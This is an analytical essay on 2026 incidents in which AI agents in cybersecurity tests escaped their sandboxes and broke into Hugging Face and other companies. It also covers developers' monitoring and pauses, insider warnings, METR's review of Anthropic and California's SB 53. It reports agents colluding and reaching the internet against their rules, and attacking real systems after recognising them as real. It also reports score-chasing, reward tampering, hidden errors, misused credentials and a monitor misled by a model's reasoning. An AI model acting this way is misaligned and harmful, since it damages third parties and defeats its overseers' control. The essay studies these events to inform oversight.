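In the most serious case, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, on 898 hacking problems. Agents working on separate problems were not supposed to communicate or go online, but they found ways to do both. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), they also reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

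The agents gained nothing by this. Most had already found the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

OpenAI's two reports give the following sequence of events.

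| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, and the on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
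| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and then to their link with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

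OpenAI disclosed the incident only a day after it made the connection. But its staff had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before the break-in, and another team had seen the first signs more than six weeks before. The leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't understand why the agents' messages mattered, so what one part of the company knew was of little use to another. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on July 19, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems.

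By July 23, OpenAI staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the research model and others in its family. On July 29, they found and shut down another version that was still running. It was only lightly used, but the delay suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of where its most troublesome model was in use.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on July 23, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On July 27 it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, which had built the tests. It told the public on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

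In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's infrastructure through one of them. An internal research model broke into another company, but stopped when it realised that its target was real.

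These break-ins involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched, or about 1 in 23,500. Even at this low rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect some break-ins. The rate may be much higher among runs that actually had a connection, since Anthropic searched every run in which Claude could have had one.

The search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It disclosed the fourth incident on September 9.

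Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly.

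The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed. When the researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack.

The September account deserves more trust than the July one, partly because it is more damaging to the company. It is also a reason to be cautious about any diagnosis a developer publishes within a week of finding a problem.

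### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by its testing partner gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The partner was again Irregular.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, also during one of Irregular's tests. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. It said it had informed the three companies and worked with its testing partner to change the procedures. It has not named the companies or the version of Gemini, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

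| Case | Break-ins | Developer knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | September 9 |
| Google | May | Late July | September 18 |

Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported that Google said the incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider them a case of misalignment. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July and later withdrew it. Google may have better grounds, because Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the targets as real. But Anthropic's research model stopped too, and only repeated trials showed that it usually wouldn't have. Google would need to publish similar trials, or let outsiders run them, to make its claim convincing.

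The disclosures seem to have started with one victim, Hugging Face, which noticed an intruder and helped OpenAI identify what its agents had done. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular told other developers. If Hugging Face had been less watchful, the incidents from the first half of the year might have stayed unknown for much longer. This reflects badly on the developers' own monitoring, but it is a strong argument for disclosure, because one company's report led others to find the same problem.

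### OpenAI's pause and the cost of monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face break-in. The other was an unreleased model called Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI decided it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

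OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its full report on August 26. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

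OpenAI acted on a suspicion that Astra had Critical capabilities. It hadn't established that, so its promise to halt did not strictly apply. The company also announced that it was rewriting the framework. The slowdown didn't keep the product line off the market for long. By November 17, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a released version, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the best models available.

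OpenAI's new monitoring may matter more than the two weeks. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this works as planned, OpenAI would stop a dangerous run in about an hour. In July, eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to its agents.

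OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored. If the monitored work took up a quarter of R&D compute, monitoring would use another 5%, nearly as much as the 6% that Anthropic's safety research used in one week of July. A measure of effort that counts only research would miss this compute, although monitoring is aimed more directly at keeping models under control than much of the research is.

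Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI won't bill customers for the overhead, so the company bears the cost itself. It will have an ongoing reason to cut back on monitoring if competitors do without it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, called the slowdown a good first step but said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). An alarm that goes off within half an hour limits the harm an agent can do, but a fast agent can do a lot of damage in that time. OpenAI has also started to prevent incidents by better isolating its test environments from the internet and from each other, though it was still putting this in place in late August.

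### Why Anthropic saw no need for a general pause

On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. It argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's incidents also differed from OpenAI's in that Claude had used a connection that people had left open, while OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment.

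In this case, Anthropic said that it was safe enough to go on. It did not rely on the argument in its scaling policy that a careful company achieves little by stopping while its rivals continue. Outsiders can test the safety claim more easily than a prediction about what rivals would do, and some of Anthropic's later findings count against it.

Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In September it added that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught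 the behaviour reliably.

Anthropic had said that it didn't need a pause, but its August 31 post disclosed that for several weeks it had suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models. Most of this training had resumed by then, though some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. OpenAI had continued much of its work after announcing a pause, so the two companies differed less than they had seemed to in mid-August.

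### An afterthought, or a system that learns

One interpretation of these events is that the companies treated control as an afterthought. OpenAI already had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning, and ran them on most of its internal coding agents and many of its large training runs, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents reached Hugging Face. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had removed safeguards from some models and then supervised those models less closely than the ones that still had safeguards, though closer supervision would not have required a scientific breakthrough.

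OpenAI's explanation is that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. If so, it misjudged where the danger was, which is a lesser fault than indifference. But it did not respond adequately to the May observations or the June alert, neither of which depended on a new monitor.

On a more favourable interpretation, the companies learn from their mistakes. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures, delayed valuable training and took on a large running cost. Anthropic also made some expensive changes before anyone knew of these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability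 and privacy. These decisions are better evidence that Anthropic was paying attention than anything it did in August, because it made them without being forced to by public embarrassment.

The most useful fact for deciding between the two interpretations would be how long the next incident lasts before the developer notices it. If OpenAI's agents escape again and staff stop them within an hour, the company will have learned something. If stopping them takes another week, the monitoring will have been mostly for show, or much weaker than OpenAI thinks.

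Repeated failures matter too, but they are hard to count fairly. OpenAI clearly failed to learn in July, when it repaired one weakness and restarted its tests two days after the outage, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The six further incidents it disclosed on September 16 are harder to interpret. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. These incidents are hard to interpret because OpenAI introduced a formal process for reporting such cases at the same time, and a company that looks harder will find more. Judging the August changes would require comparing incidents from before and after them at a similar level of monitoring.

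Outside confirmation is important because most of the evidence that the new safeguards work comes from the companies. OpenAI improved its monitor using what it had learned from the Hugging Face case, then found that it detected that same case very well, but it may do worse on something unfamiliar. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and the safety group Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour for OpenAI and published their own findings on the same day as the company. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks, wide access to transcripts, and interviews with employees who may share confidential information. Neither arrangement regularly tests whether the alarms work, which would require an outsider to stage an escape without warning and time the response.

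The evidence so far suggests that control was partly an afterthought at OpenAI until July, and that Anthropic took it more seriously in training than in tests run by others. Both have since behaved much more like companies that learn. Google gives less reason for confidence because it took about seven weeks to confirm its incidents, and did so only after a newspaper had reported them. Meta disclosed its case within about two weeks of Irregular's notice, but blamed its partner.

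### What contained incidents suggest about the larger risk

Bengio and colleagues name capability, tendency and opportunity as the conditions for an active loss of control. OpenAI's agents came closest to meeting the capability condition. They divided up work, shared what they found and kept going for days without anyone directing them. Human error and weak isolation gave the models at all four companies an opportunity.

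There is much less evidence that the models tend to undermine human control, so these incidents should not be treated as small, failed takeovers. The models broke rules because they were trying to complete a test. Redwood attributed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents to a drive for high scores, not to a longer-term scheme. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in when they saw what the others were doing.

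The test conditions also make the models look more dangerous than they would be in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. However, every new model goes through internal training and testing before it has those protections. If a developer ever builds a system that would resist control, the developer will probably first encounter it at that stage, without the protections in place.

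The long delays before detection are the most worrying part of the record. The agents wrote out their reasoning in plain language, and many wrote explicitly that they were attacking real systems. OpenAI still took more than a week to notice the break-in, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest case. A model that tried to avoid detection would presumably take longer to find.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how ordinary carelessness in training could make the problem worse. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own rewards and tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. The company attributes much of the difference to its screening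 of training environments, but admits that by spring it was producing new environments faster than it could check them.

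## What insiders say, and what their companies do

The break-ins of 2026 alarmed many of the people who build these models, and that summer some of them began to criticise their industry in public. A few colleagues had already resigned in February. Insiders can see unreleased models and know how managers respond to warnings, so they can report things that published frameworks leave out. They also have shares, careers and reputations at stake, which can lead them to overstate or understate the risk.

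### Resignations and an open letter

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within one week in February, warning of risks. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises, and that employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI when it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In The New York Times, Hitzig warned that the company's archive of private conversations would tempt it to manipulate people, and called for independent oversight and other ways to fund free access.

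Little of this concerns loss of control. Sharma gave few details about what had gone wrong at Anthropic, and Hitzig was mainly worried about advertising. The two departures and OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team the same month are evidence that commercial pressure affects decisions, but we can't infer much from them about whether either company neglects the risk of misaligned AI.

Lifland and colleagues report that over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in late July. The signatories asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules needed to pace automated AI development.

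That is a modest request, because someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature could still want the tools to exist, and the signatories did not ask their own employers to do anything. It is also hard to say how representative they are. If frontier developers employed 20,000 people between them, 1,000 signatories would be one in twenty of them. Still, it is unusual for so many people to ask a government for the means to hold back their own products.

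The letter left open what pacing would involve. A week later, Lifland and colleagues proposed several rules a government could impose. One would make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of that research, so auditors would not need to decide whether it counted as safety or capability work. A second rule would let companies automate their research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. A third would limit the existential risk that a company may create, for example to less than 1% a month, which would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year.

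Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

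*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Coxon's argument in more detail. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, though not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. His closest thing to a demand was that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

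Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. In that reply he gave the estimate quoted earlier, a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and were not clearly on track to.

Hubinger knows the state of this research about as well as anyone, so his admission that there is no plan is strong evidence. It also matches what Future of Life Institute researchers found when they looked for published strategies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His 10% estimate deserves less weight, because running a research team doesn't give anyone special insight into the next decade.

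The lack of a plan would be a sign of neglect if more people, compute or time would produce one sooner, but it does not prove neglect by itself. Medicine has no plan for curing every cancer either, despite decades of generous funding. Heading for superintelligence at full speed without a plan is harder to defend, and that was Coxon's complaint. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that other researchers told NPR much the same.

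### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay saying that developers must improve their models more slowly. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also wrote that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

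Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when activists first called for one, because researchers could not have made good use of the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in interesting ways, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

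Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of antitrust law.
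3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which is about checking. That step does not require the company to train or release a model later than it otherwise would. Amodei acknowledges this when he describes pacing as something that requires coordination and should not make developers lose their commercial advantage or the United States lose its lead.

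Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk also voiced support for pacing, but xAI did not share Grok 4's test results as promised, so there is little reason to rely on his support. OpenAI had at least paused some of its training in August.

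### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR was already examining Anthropic when the essay came out. From August 12 to October 29, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

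On November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
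|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

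METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration in AI progress. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

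Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI helps each researcher do about ten times as much work. Suppose more training compute and better methods each used to contribute half of the progress in capability. If total progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving three times as fast (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace without extra compute takes nine times as much work (3² = 9). Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

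The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. With a speed-up of 1.4, the same calculation gives methods improving 1.8 times as fast and researchers doing a little over three times as much work.

Safety researchers use AI too, but it has probably sped up their work less than it has sped up building models. AI currently helps most where a computer can check the answer, and in much of the research on loss of control, a computer can't. For example, it is hard to grade an experiment on whether a model would resist correction in a situation it has never faced. The acceleration has therefore probably widened the gap between what Anthropic can build and what it knows how to control.

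Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The figure of 6% for one week in July is therefore still based on the company's own count.

### What Anthropic told the public about its speed

Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold that is met when two years' progress happens in one year and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still called a factor above two plausible.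 METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "not yet" gave readers the wrong idea. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. The company's filing for its share sale says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

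Anthropic had argued that its new policy would make it more honest about danger, because crossing a threshold no longer forces it to stop. This case is evidence against that, because even without an automatic pause, the company told the public less than it had written privately about a threshold it was close to crossing. But we know this only because Anthropic showed METR the private version and let it publish the comparison.

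Anthropic's redactions, which covered most of the key evidence, are harder to judge. METR could say when its conclusions depended on something it had to leave out, but readers can't check those conclusions, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

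### Wanting a joint slowdown and speeding up alone

METR's estimate covers the year from October 2025 to October 2026, and about eleven months of that had passed when Amodei published the essay. The estimate therefore shows how fast Anthropic was moving when he became worried, but it can't show whether the company slowed down afterwards. This weakens the contrast that news reports drew between METR's finding and his call for a slowdown.

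Anthropic's chief executive could be sincere even if the company did keep accelerating. Suppose a developer with one rival rates the possible outcomes out of 10: 8 if both slow down, 5 if both race, 9 if only the developer races, and 2 if only the rival races. The developer does better by racing whether the rival slows down (9 instead of 8) or races (5 instead of 2). Yet it would gladly sign an enforceable agreement that both slow down, because it rates that outcome 8 and both racing only 5.

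A developer that secretly preferred racing would also move fast, so we can't tell from speed alone which kind of company Anthropic is. Actions that make an agreement easier to reach are better evidence, because only a company that wants an agreement benefits from them. Anthropic has published compute figures, given METR access and promised lasting access for outside evaluators, all without waiting for its rivals. Its redactions are also consistent with wanting an agreement, since releasing methods that speed up other developers would defeat the purpose of pacing. But dropping the check on compute is inconsistent with that aim, because any agreement to slow down would need outsiders to verify how companies divide their chips, and METR was in a good position to find out how well that works.

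Racing during negotiations can also do harm. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on nuclear missiles in 1969, and in 1970 the United States started deploying missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets. The 1972 agreement did not restrict such missiles, and the Soviet Union built its own. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, later said he wished he had thought through the implications more carefully. American leaders probably did want an agreement, but their new weapons made the next one harder to reach.

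Anthropic could also slow down somewhat without an agreement. Gan's model implies that a company that did this would lose more than it gained, but would still make everyone else safer. Returning to the pace of 2025 would be far from a halt. If critical capabilities are 18 months away at twice that pace, they are three years away at the 2025 pace. This would provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants, as long as his rivals slowed down as well.

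### Models that staff doubt they can release

On November 24, days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026), they described systems far more capable than anything on sale, which were difficult and in some cases impossible to contain or control even during internal tests.

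Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group of customers, or stop training more powerful models. Some thought the problem was fixable. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back, Mills reported.

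The sources who described a model as impossible to control probably meant that models kept getting around the restrictions in tests, as several did that summer, but that staff could still switch them off. If they meant it literally, control would already have been lost. Two dozen anonymous sources at companies with thousands of employees can show that a serious debate is going on, but not which side has more support.

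Anthropic's reply is right about internal use. Keeping a model in-house protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but does little to stop the model from sabotaging its owner's research or escaping from its data centre. It could even increase the danger. The company might look cautious while still using the model to build a stronger one as fast as before, and outsiders would see less of what was happening. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration METR found is hard to see in public models alone and becomes clear only when unreleased ones are included.

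### Who speaks and who stays silent

Resignations are a poor guide to what most employees think. Suppose 30 of a company's 1,000 researchers think it is reckless, and three of them resign publicly. Outsiders hear from those three and from none of the 970 who are satisfied. But outsiders might still hear from only three if 500 researchers thought the company was reckless and nearly all of them stayed because they hoped to do more good inside or were waiting for their shares to vest.

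Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that spring and later helped found the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The fact that few former staff complained before then is therefore weak evidence that they had no complaints.

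Statements from people who stay are therefore more informative than resignations. Hubinger, the two employees who agreed with Coxon, and the signatories of the July letter all kept their jobs. But people who stay are also a selected group. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a more cautious company, and it has attracted people who already believed that AI could be catastrophic, so a 10% estimate from an employee there partly reflects who applies to work at Anthropic.

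Shares give employees a reason to avoid saying anything that would put off investors or prompt strict regulation. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. That is good evidence that he believes what he says about the risk, though it doesn't show that he is right.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

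Sceptics suspect that talk of danger is advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", Fortune reported. An earlier warning did attract a great deal of publicity. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that Amodei had helped create, for fear that people would misuse it. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

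A good advertisement would suggest that the product is extremely powerful and that its maker can be trusted with it. Amodei's essay fits that description fairly well, since it presents Anthropic as the company that acts first and proposes a slowdown that would let leading developers keep their advantage. Hubinger's statement fits badly. Two months before the company sold shares, he told the public that it had no plan for the most dangerous systems and wasn't clearly on track to find one, which few customers would find reassuring.

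People with nothing to sell are worried too, which the marketing theory can't explain. The AI researchers whose median answer was 5% in the 2023 survey mostly didn't work at frontier developers, and Turing and Wiener wrote about losing control of machines long before there was an AI industry. Some warnings may well be self-serving, but Hugging Face's logs recorded a real intrusion.

A related charge is that leading companies want regulation because it would keep out new competitors. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to spare smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. His proposal for mandatory outside testing, as besthub.dev summarises it, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers that have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These thresholds would exempt nearly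 all start-ups.

It would help medium-sized rivals less. If testing cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. A rule that exempts small companies can therefore still favour the largest ones.

But the same proposal would let governments block a dangerous release and would tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue, so Anthropic would have more to lose than anyone if its own model failed. Companies can safely propose strict laws that they don't expect to pass. How they lobby on bills that might pass and whether they obey existing laws are better evidence of what they want.

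## What governments require and check

Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and OpenAI opposed it. But in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked the state to make the law stricter, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law had not required anyone to report the break-in.

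Government rules can offset the effects of competition only if they cover the risk of losing control of AI, someone checks compliance, and breaking the rules is worse for developers than obeying them.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish a safety framework and follow it.

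The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One listed cause is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The company must also cover models it uses only internally, including the risk that they get around oversight. It sends summaries of those internal assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

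SB 53 does not require the state government to approve a company's framework. The company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes a company's promises legally binding but lets the company choose them, so a company can reduce its obligations by promising less.

Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes. The maximum was $10 million until late amendments reduced it, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force a company to hand over documents, which may worry the company more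 than the fine.

### Why the law missed the break-ins

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no harm results, unless this happens in a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

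Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to make agents deceive OpenAI. A better reason for not reporting is that the agents may have got past OpenAI's barriers without deceiving anyone.

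Aviation rules are stricter than SB 53 about near misses. An American airline must immediately report a failure of a plane's flight controls even if the plane lands safely, whereas SB 53 mostly requires reports of incidents that have already caused harm.

The public would not have learned much from a wider definition either. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state publishes only anonymised totals. The first totals are due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If Google had been required to report its incidents, state officials would have known by about mid-August, five weeks before the public. The 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records never has to report. Anthropic took about seven months to find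 its earliest case.

OpenAI proposed extending the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wants to define the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not a model sabotaging its own developer's research or monitoring, which is closer to what people fear in a loss of control.

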